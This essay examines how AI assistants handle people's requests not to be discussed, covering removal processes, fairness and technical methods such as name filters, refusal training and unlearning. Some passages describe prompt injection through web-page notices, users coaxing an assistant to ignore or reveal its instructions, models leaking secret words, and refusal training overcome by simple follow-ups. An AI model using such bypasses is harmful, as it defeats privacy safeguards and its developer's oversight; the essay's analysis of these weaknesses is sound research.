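Leaving someone out still harms readers. A reader who knows about the council minutes can go and read them, but people use a guide because they don't know what exists. A paper archive's catalogue may at least show the gap by listing a folder as closed until 2060, whereas an assistant's answer gives no sign that anything is missing. If most people come to find their sources through three or four assistants, and all of them omit the same person, the effect will be nearly the same as locking the archive.

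The assistant can limit the damage by considering what the user wants to know. If someone asks how the town came to build on its flood meadow, it should describe the planning quarrel and say where to find the minutes, even though the minutes name Varnholt. It could also tell anyone researching a family or a biography that its answers about private people are incomplete and that local archives may have more. It would have to give this warning whichever private person the user asked about, because otherwise the warning would reveal who had asked not to be discussed.

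### Wishes that outlive the person

The GDPR does not cover people who have died. Ireland's Data Protection Commission can't take up complaints about a dead person's data, according to its *Does the GDPR apply to deceased persons?* EU countries may make their own rules, and Romania keeps documents about a person's private life closed until 40 years after their death. Surviving relatives keep their own rights, which sometimes protect the dead indirectly. For example, if an AI assistant says that a dead man had Huntington's disease, it also reveals that each of his children had a 50% chance of inheriting it.

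Philosophers have long disputed whether the dead can be wronged. Epicurus taught that death is nothing to us, because when it comes we no longer exist, which suggests that going against a dead woman's wish harms nobody. George Pitcher argued in 1984 that it harms the living woman she once was, whose hopes were going to be defeated although she didn't know it. People who side with Epicurus can have other reasons to keep quiet. A promise to a dying friend still binds them, and the living would confide in each other less if they expected everything to be told after they died.

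Franz Kafka left notes asking his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, diaries and letters unread. Kafka died in 1924, and Brod published *The Trial* the following year. Brod defended this by saying he had told Kafka he would refuse, so Kafka could have chosen another executor if he had meant it. That is a decent answer to the charge that Brod broke a promise, and readers gained a great deal. But his defense is a weaker justification for the later publication of Kafka's love letters, which, like Salinger's letters, were written for one reader.

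Kafka asked for his papers to be burned, but he didn't ask his friends to stop talking about him, which would have been a much larger demand. An assistant that refused to discuss *The Trial* today would protect nothing. But if a novelist died last month and someone leaked the draft she had asked her sister to burn, an assistant could decline to summarize it and still answer questions about her life.

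Claims on behalf of the dead usually weaken with time. Days after the former French president François Mitterrand died in January 1996, his doctor published a book revealing that Mitterrand had been ill with cancer since his first year in office, while official bulletins reported good health. His widow and children persuaded a court to stop sales. In Éditions Plon v. France (2004), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the temporary ban, imposed when the family's grief was fresh, but not the permanent one that followed nine months later. Krenc cites this ruling in G.'s case because it shows that the passage of time can increase the public's interest as well as reduce it.

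Few people's medical histories matter as much as a president's. If Varnholt's request was still in force when she died, a developer might reasonably keep honoring it for some years for her nephew's sake, unless he wanted the story told. The developer would have no good reason to honor it in 2090.

### Names during mourning

By custom, many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities do not say the name or show the picture of someone who has recently died. Practice varies by community, and the period may last months or years. People often use a substitute name in the meantime, and the family usually decides when people may use the real name again. After the Yolngu singer Geoffrey Gurrumul Yunupingu died in 2017, Australian newspapers called him Dr G. Yunupingu. His family later allowed the use of his full name and image again.

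The newspapers still ran long obituaries that described his blindness, his songs and his concerts abroad. The custom restricted what they called him and which pictures they showed, but not what they could report. It also applied whether or not he had asked for it, which fits Nissenbaum's theory, under which a norm can bind speakers regardless of what the individual wanted.

An assistant can follow such a custom with almost no inconvenience to the user. It can use the name the family has asked for and give a warning before it shows a photograph, as Australian broadcasters do. Keeping track of when the custom applies is harder. A model trained before the death has no information about it unless the assistant searches, and once the family has released the name, a permanent block would go against their wishes.

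### The King videos

In the autumn of 2025, people used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make realistic fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. One showed him swearing during the "I Have a Dream" speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025). *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that King's daughter Bernice had complained. On October 16, OpenAI and the King estate announced a pause on videos of him. OpenAI said it acted "at King, Inc.'s request" while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures, according to NewsNation.

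OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but said that they and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness, according to CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025). Other estates could opt out too. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) mentions similar criticism over videos of Robin Williams and Stephen Hawking.

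The pause makes sense for fake videos. They showed King saying things he never said, some viewers would have believed them, and they aren't evidence of anything he did. But the pause also had a drawback, because a museum might want to reconstruct a speech that nobody filmed, and an estate with a veto can refuse that as easily as a cruel joke. Families also don't always agree. In 2014 King's estate, which his sons controlled, sued his daughter Bernice over his Nobel medal and his Bible. "The family" may mean whoever holds the legal rights, who may not be the person who knew best what the dead man wanted.

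Giving an estate the same control over discussion would be indefensible, because it could then stop assistants from mentioning that a Boston University committee found plagiarism in King's dissertation, or from explaining what the FBI recorded and why. The film *Selma* (2014) illustrates a better rule. The estate had licensed the rights to King's speeches to another studio, so the director wrote new ones for the actor, but she didn't need permission to tell the story of the marches.

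Some requests to an assistant fall between depiction and discussion, such as when a teacher asks it to answer a class's questions as King. The words would be invented, as in the videos, but the students would know that, and the exercise might lead them to read his real speeches. If a student asks for a quotation for an essay, the assistant should drop the role and quote only what King actually said.

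## Who decides requests, and whether people are treated equally

King's estate could complain directly to OpenAI about the videos. People without famous names mostly have to fill in a form, and the company whose assistant gave the answer then decides whether their objection is justified.

### What the companies ask for

Anyone can ask OpenAI to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers, even without an account. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* requires them to list the personal details that appear, link to the chats, prove their identity (with a passport, for example) and explain precisely why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. A representative can apply for them. If OpenAI agrees, the information can still appear in search engines and other companies' assistants, so the person has to ask each company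 separately.

Most of this is reasonable. The links let OpenAI see the answer, and the identity check makes it harder for a rival to pose as the person. But Ilse Varnholt would first have to ask ChatGPT about herself, perhaps several times, since its answers vary. She couldn't link to the chat in which ChatGPT told a neighbor about the planning quarrel, because only the neighbor has that chat.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, asks for a name and email address, a screenshot or description of the answer, the prompt, and any web addresses that the answer cited. It warns that its ability to find one person in its training data is limited, because it doesn't link that data to individuals. It considers each request under local law and may refuse, for example if there is a public interest in keeping the information available, but it doesn't list the factors it weighs. In its *Notice On Model Training*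 (2024), since replaced, Anthropic promised a reasonable effort to correct false answers but said this "may not always be possible".

Google lets Europeans ask it to delist pages under the Google Spain ruling. Its "Results about you" tool also monitors search results for a person's phone number or home address and lets them request removal. In *Stay in control of your personal information online*, Wong (2026) reported that over 10 million people had used the tool and that Google was adding passport, driver's license and Social Security numbers, starting in the United States. People have to give Google the numbers they want it to look for.

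Wong doesn't say whether a removal also affects AI Overviews or Gemini. It should affect AI Overviews, since delisting a page achieves little if a summary of it still appears above the search results. Gemini is a harder case, because it may have learned the same information in training.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, also includes a privacy rule that applies even to people who haven't made a request. The models must not give out private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online", and what counts as private depends partly on context. The models can provide information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In OpenAI's example, a model can give out the phone number of a mayor's office but not her personal cell number. Neither users nor the companies that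 build products on OpenAI's models can turn the rule off.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since that version, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the privacy rule.

The rule protects Varnholt's home address even if she has never heard of OpenAI. It may not help the electrician much, because it doesn't settle whether a burglary conviction from 23 years ago is private or sensitive.

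### The minister and the electrician under OpenAI's factors

When someone makes a request, OpenAI may consider nine factors. The table applies them to the transport minister, who wants assistants to leave out the investigation, and to the electrician, who wants them to leave out his burglaries.

| OpenAI's factor | The minister's investigation | The electrician's burglaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role in public life | Concerns how she uses her office | No public role, but he does have a trade |
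| Accuracy | True, if the answer adds that she faces no charges | True |
| Ongoing relevance | Current | 23 years old, with no trouble since |
| Sensitivity | Low | Unclear, since OpenAI's examples are health and religion |
| Public interest | High, especially before an election | Customers want to know, but the law treats the conviction as spent |
| Impact on the person | Could cost her the election | Could cost him his livelihood |
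| Official sources | Depends on whether prosecutors have confirmed it | A court convicted him, but circumstances have changed |
| Convictions and allegations | No outcome yet | A clear outcome, long ago |
| Whether the person was a child | No | No, he was 20 |

The minister's request would almost certainly fail, and it should. The decision would be harder if the only source were a newspaper quoting unnamed officials, prosecutors wouldn't comment, and she denied that there was any investigation. OpenAI judges accuracy from what the person sends and says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". A denial from the person with the most to lose isn't good evidence, but the factors don't settle how much weight to give one newspaper report, or what should happen if the investigation continues for six years without charges.

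The electrician's request could be granted or refused. More factors favor him than count against him, but OpenAI says that one heavily weighted factor may outweigh several others. It also sees a public interest in information that helps users assess "professional services and expertise", which could apply to his customers. One reviewer might refuse his request for that reason, while another following the same published factors might grant it because the burglaries are so old.

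### Requests in chats and on web pages

People don't always use the form. Suppose someone types, "I'm Ilse Varnholt, and I don't want you to talk about me." The assistant has no good way to check who is typing. Users choose their own account names (one renamed an account David Mayer in 2024), and a photographed passport could be somebody else's. The user might be Varnholt, an old opponent from the council or a bored teenager. If the assistant applied the request to all its users' conversations, anyone could stop it from discussing anyone else by typing one sentence.

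Believing the claim does little harm within that one chat, because any user can normally tell an assistant to drop a subject. But the assistant shouldn't promise Varnholt that it will keep quiet when other people ask, because it usually can't make that happen. It should tell her about the form.

The assistant also shouldn't reveal more because a user claims to be the person being discussed. Someone who says she is Varnholt and asks for Varnholt's home address either knows it already or isn't Varnholt. The blogging nurse's manager might pose as her and give the assistant permission to connect the nurse's pen name with her legal name.

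A notice on a web page could reach far more chats, since an assistant may read it whenever it looks the person up. Varnholt might post one on the gardening club's site, asking AI systems not to discuss her. But the assistant can't be sure who wrote it, and attackers also use text addressed to language models to take control of them (prompt injection). OpenAI's Model Spec therefore gives web pages no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. The same rule should apply to requests not to be discussed, because if such notices worked as commands, fraudulent investment firms could use them to stop assistants from discussing them.

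Still, a notice that looks genuine is some evidence that Varnholt would rather not be discussed. That may be enough for an assistant to leave out the planning quarrel when a user is merely curious, but it shouldn't be enough when the user is a client about to hire her.

A request is better evidence of a person's wishes when it appears on a page that person controls. If the nurse writes at the top of her blog that she doesn't want anyone to work out her name, the request almost certainly comes from the blogger, and nobody needs to identify her to establish that. A notice may suit her better than OpenAI's form, which would require her to send proof of her legal identity with a request about her blog. OpenAI would then hold a record of the connection she wants to keep secret.

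Website owners can also use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers not to crawl their sites. Anthropic's 2024 notice said that its crawler obeyed these files. Treating them as commands makes sense because the owners are deciding about their own pages. Varnholt has no similar authority over the council's minutes or the local paper.

### Who knows to ask

Equal treatment means that two people get the same decision if their situations are the same in every respect that bears on whether an assistant should discuss them, even if one is richer or writes a better letter asking not to be discussed. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar rule that models should apply the same standards across similar situations. In its example, a model that gives Mike's proof of the Pythagorean theorem five out of five shouldn't give Maria 4.5 for an identical one.

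Deborah Dwyer objected that the newspapers' programs favor people who know how to ask. Her objection applies here too, however carefully the reviewers work. Suppose another electrician also burgled two houses at 20 and has behaved just as well since, but doesn't know he can ask. Customers will learn about his burglaries but not the first man's.

The best evidence on who asks comes from search engines. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram et al., 2019), a study by a team at Google, covers 3.2 million web addresses that people asked Google to delist over five years. Google delisted a little under half of them. Private individuals made most of the requests, so the right isn't used mainly by politicians and celebrities. But just 1,000 requesters made 16% of the requests, and many of these requesters were law firms and reputation management companies acting for clients.

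Those figures are old, and they don't show that people with lawyers win more often. Their cases might even be weaker, since someone with a strong case has less need to pay for help. But a lawyer could easily make a difference, because the process relies on what the person sends. The electrician might write that it was long ago and he is sorry, while a lawyer would attach proof that the conviction is spent, point out that he has no public role, and mention the English businessman who won a similar case.

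A developer could reduce this advantage by replacing the form's box for "detailed reasons" with specific questions, such as how old the conviction is, whether the law treats it as spent and whether the person has been in trouble since. AI assistants can also help people write good requests for free, which might do more for the electrician than any change to the form. But neither would help the man who doesn't know he can make a request.

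### Which country the person lives in

OpenAI bases its removal process on "some privacy laws", including the GDPR, and Anthropic also considers requests under local law. So the electrician may succeed if he lives in France, while a man in Ohio with the same record has no right he can use.

This isn't necessarily the developer's fault, since each country's legislature makes its own choices about old convictions. An American customer might also object if European law determined what an assistant could tell her about a tradesman in Ohio. In 2019, the EU's highest court held that EU law requires Google to delist a page across the EU, but not in every country.

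American law rarely requires a developer to leave out a true fact, but the developer can still choose to, as Cleveland.com did when it removed names from old crime stories. A developer that thinks a French electrician's burglaries no longer matter to his customers should have a reason for thinking an Ohio electrician's still do. The Ohio electrician's inability to sue is a reason to treat him differently, but it has nothing to do with the merits of his request. The developer could at least review both requests by the same standard and then explain any difference the law requires.

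Treating people differently by country is hardest to defend for home addresses and identity numbers. A stranger has no more need for a person's passport number in one country than in another, so a rule that withholds it should apply everywhere from the start.

### If everyone asked

One way to test a policy is to imagine that everyone it could apply to makes a request. This may soon be realistic, since AI agents can fill in forms and a person could tell one to send a request to every developer.

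Users would lose very little if every private person asked assistants to withhold their home address. But if every official under investigation asked for silence and got it, voters could learn nothing from an assistant about any investigation until it ended. A policy of granting officials' requests would therefore be bad even if only one minister had asked.

Old convictions are a less clear case. If every tradesman with a spent conviction asked for it not to be mentioned, customers would lose some information they want. But a legislature that makes convictions spent has already accepted much of that loss, and it did so for everyone. If a developer is willing to accept it too, the fairest policy is to stop volunteering private people's spent convictions, whether or not they ask. An electrician who didn't ask would then be treated the same as one who did. The developer would still need exceptions,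 such as for jobs with children where the law requires disclosure.

If a developer would be willing to grant a certain request to everyone, it should usually do so without waiting to be asked. People would then need to make requests only when the developer can't know the relevant facts without being told, such as an error in an answer or a particular danger to the person.

Varnholt's bare wish to have the planning quarrel left out does badly on this test. If everyone who ever quarreled at a council meeting asked for the same, assistants would know much less about local politics. Granting her request now may still be fair. A library can let readers keep books past the due date if nobody else wants them, even though it couldn't run if every reader did this with every book. A small favor is fair if anyone can ask for it on the same terms, but the developer must be ready to stop granting it if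 the gaps in what assistants know begin to matter.

### People with the same name

The woman who asked a developer to keep her out of answers could make her case, but nobody consulted the sculptor who shares her name. The sculptor found out about the request only when galleries couldn't learn about her. It seems unfair for someone to lose the chance to be found because of a stranger's wish, particularly when she wants the opposite.

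A passport doesn't prove that the person making a request is the person the answer describes. A woman's passport might show that she is called Ilse Varnholt and was born in 1951, but the council minutes that name an Ilse Varnholt probably don't give a birth date. The developer needs evidence that connects her to the answer, such as an old address or a letter from the council. OpenAI's public list of factors doesn't mention namesakes.

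OpenAI refuses to act when it can't tie information to the person asking, so the outcome can depend on how common the person's name is, regardless of the merits of the request. Someone called Ilse Varnholt can easily show that a false accusation is about her, but this may be much harder for someone called Kim Min-jun, since about a fifth of South Koreans have the surname Kim. A company that refuses whenever it is unsure will therefore fail people from some countries more often than others.

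When people share a name, a developer should limit any restriction to the person or claim it can identify. If the developer knows that the woman who complained is an accountant in Leeds, the assistant can decline to discuss her and still describe a sculptor with the same name. If an accusation is false of everyone with the name, the assistant can stop repeating it without blocking the name. If the developer can't distinguish two people, it shouldn't block discussion of both because one of them asked, unless someone is in serious danger. In that case, it should try to keep the restriction as brief and narrow as possible.

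The sculptor also needs somewhere to complain, because OpenAI's form is for people who want ChatGPT to leave information out, and she wants information restored. Turley had the same problem when ChatGPT refused to name him, although he had only wanted a false story corrected.

### The Milan ruling

In October 2026, a Milan court found that Google's delisting process did not comply with Articles 17 and 21 of the GDPR because it relied too heavily on standardized, automated replies, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*. Members of Algopolio, an Italian digital rights association, had brought the collective action.

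The court ordered Google to let people attach documents to their delisting requests and to give anyone it refuses an understandable reason that refers to their own case, but it didn't order Google to delist anything (D'Enrico, 2026, *Diritto all’oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura*). Google had until November 15 to make the changes and would owe 20,000 euros for each day of delay.

Google disagreed and said it would appeal. A spokesman said that dedicated teams carefully examine each case in a rigorous and fair process, according to Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026). There seems to be no news yet of the appeal's outcome or whether Google met the deadline.

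Google's description of its teams could be true and the court could still be right. If a careful reviewer sends a stock reply, the recipient can't tell that the review was careful or know what to do next. If Google refused because it had no proof of an acquittal, the recipient can send the judgment, but if it refused because the recipient holds public office, more documents won't help. Vincenzo Morabito, Algopolio's president, said that a right really exists only if people can exercise it.

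The Milan court's ruling is about a search engine, and it doesn't bind regulators in other countries. But Articles 17 and 21 of the GDPR apply to AI developers too. OpenAI already invites supporting evidence, so it would have less trouble with the first part of the order than with the second. According to noyb, Arve Hjalmar Holmen got a template reply, which is the kind of answer the court objected to.

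Writing individual reasons costs money, and a developer that receives a million requests will be tempted to have a language model do it. The model could write the electrician a clear letter that mentions his burglaries, his age and the 23 years since, even if nobody had weighed those facts. Barbara Randazzo, one of the claimants' lawyers, told Sky TG24 that the court requires individualized, non-automated procedures. Such a letter would be individualized but automated. I worry less about whether a model drafts the letter than about whether a person can change the decision when the letter contains a mistake.

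### Companies, regulators and courts

There are good reasons for developers to decide requests first. They can check what their assistants produce and fix a wrong birthday in days. The dispute over the doctor's name in Le Soir's archive lasted 13 years, and the public record still shows no ruling on Max Schrems's date of birth. Most people would never get a correction if every request had to go through a regulator.

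But developers have interests of their own. Refusing a request carries little risk if the person is unlikely to complain to a regulator, and granting one can be an easy way to end a dispute. A developer might refuse the electrician, who can't afford a lawyer, and give in to a surgeon who can. Yet patients have more reason to know about the surgeon's suspension than customers have to know about the burglaries.

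The electrician can challenge a refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell people that they can complain to their data protection authority. But nobody can challenge the decision to grant the surgeon's request, because his patients don't know that the assistant has left anything out. If only refusals are reviewed, assistants will gradually withhold more information.

To correct for this, someone outside the company should check a sample of the requests it granted as well as those it refused. They could also test for equal treatment by submitting invented cases with the same facts but different names, countries and letterheads. If the request on a law firm's letterhead succeeds more often, the company is treating people unequally, which it might never have found by reviewing its decisions one at a time.

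Requests from officials need different treatment. A developer that hopes to sell software to the minister's government has a reason to please her, and a regulator may depend on the same government for its budget. It would be safer for developers to have a fixed rule against removing accurate, well-sourced information about how officials use their office. If the minister thinks her case is exceptional, she can take it to a court, which would have to hear the other side and publish its reasons.

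### Public rules and private lists

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), public rules matter for fairness because people need to understand why AI treats them as it does and be able to question it. That applies at least as much to the person discussed, who never agreed to any terms of service, as to the user. OpenAI adds that the Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, but one of those might decide a case like the electrician's.

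If developers publish exact criteria, some people will surely tailor their stories to fit them. Volokh made a similar point about writers who make exceptions for people who have received threats. But keeping the criteria secret doesn't prevent tailoring, because a law firm that files hundreds of requests will work out what succeeds. Secrecy instead puts people who make only one request in their lives at a disadvantage, since they can't learn the criteria that way.

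The list of people whose requests succeeded has to stay private, because it would attract journalists and blackmailers. When OpenAI blocked some names in 2024, it wrongly kept its reasons secret as well as the list, and Jonathan Zittrain had to ask to find out why he was on it. A developer can publish its criteria, the number of requests it grants and refuses, and some anonymized decisions without naming anybody. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages about requests don't include these figures. If someone asks whether a developer restricts answers about them, the developer should verify their identity and tell them. If it blocks someone's name on its own initiative, it should try to tell them without waiting to be asked.

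Users have some claim to know about omissions too. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, if local law makes a model leave out something that OpenAI's own rules would allow, the model must tell the user in each answer what type of information is missing and why. This is a good rule for political censorship, but it would badly hurt the electrician, because a customer who reads that ChatGPT has left out information about criminal convictions for legal reasons will probably imagine something worse than two burglaries.

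In Europe, Google shows a notice that some results may have been removed. The notice appears on most searches for a person's name, so it doesn't reveal whether that person requested delisting. An AI assistant could attach a similar notice to its answers about all private individuals, so that users would know they can't rely on it for a background check.

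## What can be done in a generative model

After a developer grants a request, it still has to make its assistant leave the person out, and every method either misses some mentions of that person or blocks answers about someone else. Suppose an accountant in Leeds and a sculptor are both named Clara Wenlow. In 2011 the accountant lost an employment tribunal case against her old firm, and a local newspaper reported it. A developer has agreed to her request to be kept out of answers. The sculptor wants galleries to find her. Other Clara Wenlows include a Victorian botanist and a cardiologist in Toronto.

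### Finding out what a model associates with a name

The developer first needs to know what its assistant would write about the accountant. Asking the assistant is not a reliable way to find out. In *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023) describe asking ChatGPT to tidy the code of a web page about one academic. ChatGPT added a paragraph about another person, whom they had never mentioned. When they asked about that person directly, it replied that it couldn't find any information about her.

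A more demanding prompt may bring out more. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses one that asks a model to list everything it remembers about a person, including less common details, without inventing anything. This gives the developer a longer list to check, but the model may still invent details despite the instruction.

WikiMem, the dataset Staufer built for his 2025 study of 200 people, tests probabilities instead of answers. It has over 5,000 test sentences covering 243 kinds of fact, from occupation to blood type. To find out whether a model links Clara Wenlow with accountancy, he would put "accountant" and 100 other occupations into a sentence such as "Clara Wenlow's occupation is …" and measure how surprising the model finds each version. The measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which adds up the surprise at each word:

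NLL = −Σ log p(word | the words before it)

A low NLL means that the model expected the sentence. On its own this would be misleading, because accountancy is a common job and the model might expect it of anybody. Staufer therefore compares the sentence about Clara with the same sentence about "this person", to see how much her name reduces the surprise. He then does the same with scrambled versions of her name, such as "Clara Wolnew", in case any English-sounding name would have had that effect:

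score = (NLL for "this person" − NLL for Clara) − average of (NLL for "this person" − NLL for a scrambled name)

If her name reduces the surprise at "accountant" by 3 and the scrambled names reduce it by 1 on average, the score is 2. The model passes if "accountant" scores higher than all 100 alternatives.

Staufer tested 15 models ranging from 410 million to 70 billion parameters. The smallest ranked the true value first only 4% of the time for lesser-known people. Larger models generally did better, but the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 19% for this group, slightly less than the 8-billion version. One Mistral model with 24 billion parameters showed no consistent knowledge of any tested fact for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. Staufer suspects that its developer had filtered or deduplicated the training data. If so, preparing the data carefully can keep a good deal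 of information about obscure people out of a model.

The method is less useful for telling the accountant from the sculptor. If a model ranks "sculptor" first, it has learned about somebody else, but a developer can't tell that from the name alone. In Staufer's tests, adding facts about the person consistently lowered the scores instead of helping, perhaps because it gave the model more plausible ways to continue. He also tested only five basic facts per person, all in English, and a developer would have to think of the tribunal case before it could test for it.

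Outsiders often can't measure the probability a commercial model assigns to a given sentence. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) works around this with a tool that supplies the first two letters of the missing word ("Clara Wenlow's occupation is ac") and has the model finish it. The tool also tries 20 random pairs of letters. If the model keeps producing the same word, the association is probably strong.

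In one study, 303 people in 19 EU countries used a tool to check what GPT-4o, a model from 2024, associated with their names. They judged 45% of its top guesses correct. It was right about sex 94% of the time and about sexual orientation more than 80% of the time, but it got only 2 of 30 occupations and 2 of 44 birth dates right. When it guessed how many people a participant had killed, it was right for seven of eight participants, presumably because the answer was zero.

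GPT-4o probably guessed much of this from people's names. Accuracy was 50% for people who thought their name gave away their national background and 28% for those who didn't. But accuracy was 61% for facts that people had seen or put online and 32% for other facts, so GPT-4o had probably also learned something about some of the participants. The participants were volunteers, most of them young, and they chose which facts to test.

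Participants considered only 4% of the results privacy violations, yet 72% said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. It is easy to say yes to a survey question, but some of their comments suggest that they really do want control, even over accurate output. Staufer and Morehouse propose that legal rights should cover associations that a model produces consistently, even false ones, but not unstable guesses. That would leave the accountant without those rights if an assistant accused her of fraud only once, even if it did so in a chat with her biggest client.

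### Stopping an answer

A name filter, like the one ChatGPT had in 2024, stops any answer that contains a listed name. A developer can add or remove one in minutes, and it works however users phrase their questions. If the list includes "Clara Wenlow", users won't read about the tribunal case under that name, but they might still read about it if the assistant writes "C. Wenlow" or "the accountant who sued her firm in 2011".

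The filter hides the sculptor, and it also stops historians from translating the botanist's letters and the accountant from getting help with her own CV. Anyone who discovered that the name was filtered could add it to a web page to stop the assistant from summarizing that page. Techdirt wrote that such filters might be the cheapest way for AI companies to avoid nuisance legal threats, but not a sustainable one. That seems right for names, but a filter suits a phone number much better, because hardly anyone else has the same number and few useful answers contain it.

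A second model can screen answers more selectively. The assistant drafts an answer, and the second model checks it against a short description of the accountant to determine whether it is about her. If it is, the assistant has to write something else. A draft about bronze casting would pass, but one about the accountant who sued her firm would fail even if it didn't name her.

*GUARD* (2025) takes a related approach. It detects material the model should withhold and restricts the output as the model writes, without changing the model. In tests on invented authors, it left the model's other abilities intact, whereas most of the methods it was compared with, which change the model, reduced the benchmark's usefulness score to zero.

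The second model will sometimes be wrong, especially when the draft is muddled. If the sculptor teaches an evening class in Leeds, the second model might mistake her for the accountant. Suppose users ask about the sculptor 10,000 times a year and the second model wrongly blocks 1% of the answers. That is 100 blocked answers, whereas a name filter would block all 10,000. But the developer has to pay for an extra check on many answers and keep a description of the accountant, probably including the tribunal case.

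### Instructions and search results

A developer can also put removal requests into the instructions that the assistant receives before each chat. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking ChatGPT about a meeting between two people in a famous scandal. ChatGPT described the meeting at first, but declined after the researchers added a list of approved removal requests to its instructions. Thousands of requests wouldn't fit in the instructions, but a developer could store them in a database and fetch the relevant ones for each question.

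This method hides what the assistant would otherwise write, without affecting anyone else, as long as the assistant works out which Clara Wenlow the user means. But the model still has the information, and a user may be able to persuade the assistant to ignore the instruction or to repeat it, and the instruction itself reveals the tribunal case.

An assistant can also give away a secret without stating it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were given a secret word, told not to mention it or hint at it, and asked to write stories. A guesser read each story and chose between two words, so chance would give 50%. The guesser chose correctly for 78% of the stories by Claude Opus 4.6 and 42% of those by GPT-5.4. When the models were told to avoid anything associated with the word, the figures fell to 25% and 9%. The stories that scored 9% still contained a strong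 clue, because a guesser who reversed every choice would have been right 91% of the time.

Single words in stories are very different from facts about accountants, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the instruction "don't mention the tribunal case" puts the case in the assistant's context every time Clara's name comes up. A general instruction not to volunteer private people's old lawsuits avoids this because it doesn't have to mention her.

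If the assistant searches the web, the developer can add the newspaper report's address to a list of pages that the search tool leaves out whenever a question is about the accountant. This works much like delisting. The sculptor's pages stay in the results, and someone investigating how the firm treats its employees can still find the report.

Copies of the report at other addresses will get through until someone adds them to the list. Removing pages also doesn't affect what the model learned in training or what a user pastes into the chat. It can even create a new error. If the assistant finds nothing about an accountant named Clara Wenlow but plenty about a sculptor with the same name, it may tell the accountant's clients that she is a sculptor.

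### Training the model to decline

Developers can train the model itself to decline questions about the accountant. They write many such questions and pair each with a refusal. They also write questions about the sculptor and the other Clara Wenlows, and pair these with ordinary answers. They then train the model further on these examples until it responds in the same way to new questions. If there are too few examples about the accountant's namesakes, the model may learn to decline whenever the name appears.

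Refusal training mostly suppresses information in a model rather than removing it. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du et al., 2026) tested this with questions about dangerous biology, not about people. A model trained to answer "I don't know" often did so on open questions, but it still picked many of the right answers on a multiple-choice test.

The model's refusals were also easy to overcome. In one version, the researchers first disrupted the model's knowledge and then trained it to refuse. It declined 63% of the questions at first, but kept refusing only 26% after a simple follow-up. A client who asks "Are you sure?" might therefore hear about the tribunal case after all, or about a made-up one.

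Gu and colleagues got better results by adjusting the model's internal activity to resemble its state when it declines a question. With the best combination, the model declined 64% of questions at first and 63% after the follow-up, so over a third still got some other answer. Speed also matters if a developer has thousands of requests to handle. On the same equipment, the new method took about six minutes, while conventional refusal training took three and a half hours.

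### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material. The developer prepares a forget set, such as the tribunal report and questions about the accountant, and a keep set of other text. Ordinary training reduces the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. The simplest kind of unlearning, gradient ascent, increases the loss on the forget set while holding it down on the keep set. In symbols, the developer adjusts the parameters θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

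L(θ) = −loss(forget set; θ) + λ × loss(keep set; θ)

The minus sign means that L falls as the model gets worse at predicting the tribunal report. The number λ sets how much weight the keep set gets. If λ is too large, the model barely forgets anything. If it is too small, training can keep lowering L by making the report less likely, even after the model has forgotten the case, which damages the rest of what the model has learned. *FAME* (2025), which tests unlearning on invented actors, found that gradient ascent wasn't viable without something to keep the model stable.

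Gradient ascent can damage a model in odd ways, even with a keep set. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option on a multiple-choice test, and models that had gone through gradient ascent chose it very often. When the researchers replaced it with "I like the weather in California", the models chose that about as often. They had learned to avoid the other four options, so their "I don't know" answers weren't honest reports of ignorance.

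Removing one fact can damage others because a model doesn't store each fact separately. The parameters that help it continue "Clara Wenlow lost her case" also help it continue "Clara Wenlow works in bronze", so changing them to remove facts about the accountant can make the model worse at describing the sculptor. The keep set protects the sculptor only if it includes enough text about her. Removal tends to do less damage to facts that have less in common with the removed one, as *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found for simple facts in a small model.

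A fact can survive if the model still produces it for a different prompt or in another language. A model that no longer completes a sentence starting with Clara's name may still name her when asked who sued the firm in 2011. In the same experiments, about half the effect carried over to languages with similar words, but little of it carried over to Russian or Portuguese. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) describes a model that was supposed to have forgotten Susan Ashley's birthplace but still stated in Spanish that she was born in Mexico.

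*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) found that gradient ascent affects proper nouns more than common nouns, which often carry the facts about a person. This is nearly the opposite of what the accountant and the sculptor need, because the model may unlearn the name they share but retain the story of an accountant who lost a tribunal case.

If the accountant had won on appeal, she might prefer a correction. Model editing can help by storing the changed fact separately and consulting it along with the original model. But Zhang and colleagues warn that related knowledge may not change to match. For example, the assistant might state that she won and then explain why she lost.

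### Retraining without the data

The most thorough method is to delete the material and retrain the model from scratch. This removes the tribunal report's influence on the model in every language and phrasing, if the developer found all the copies. Pages about the sculptor can stay in the training data if the developer can tell which pages are about whom. But training a large model can take months.

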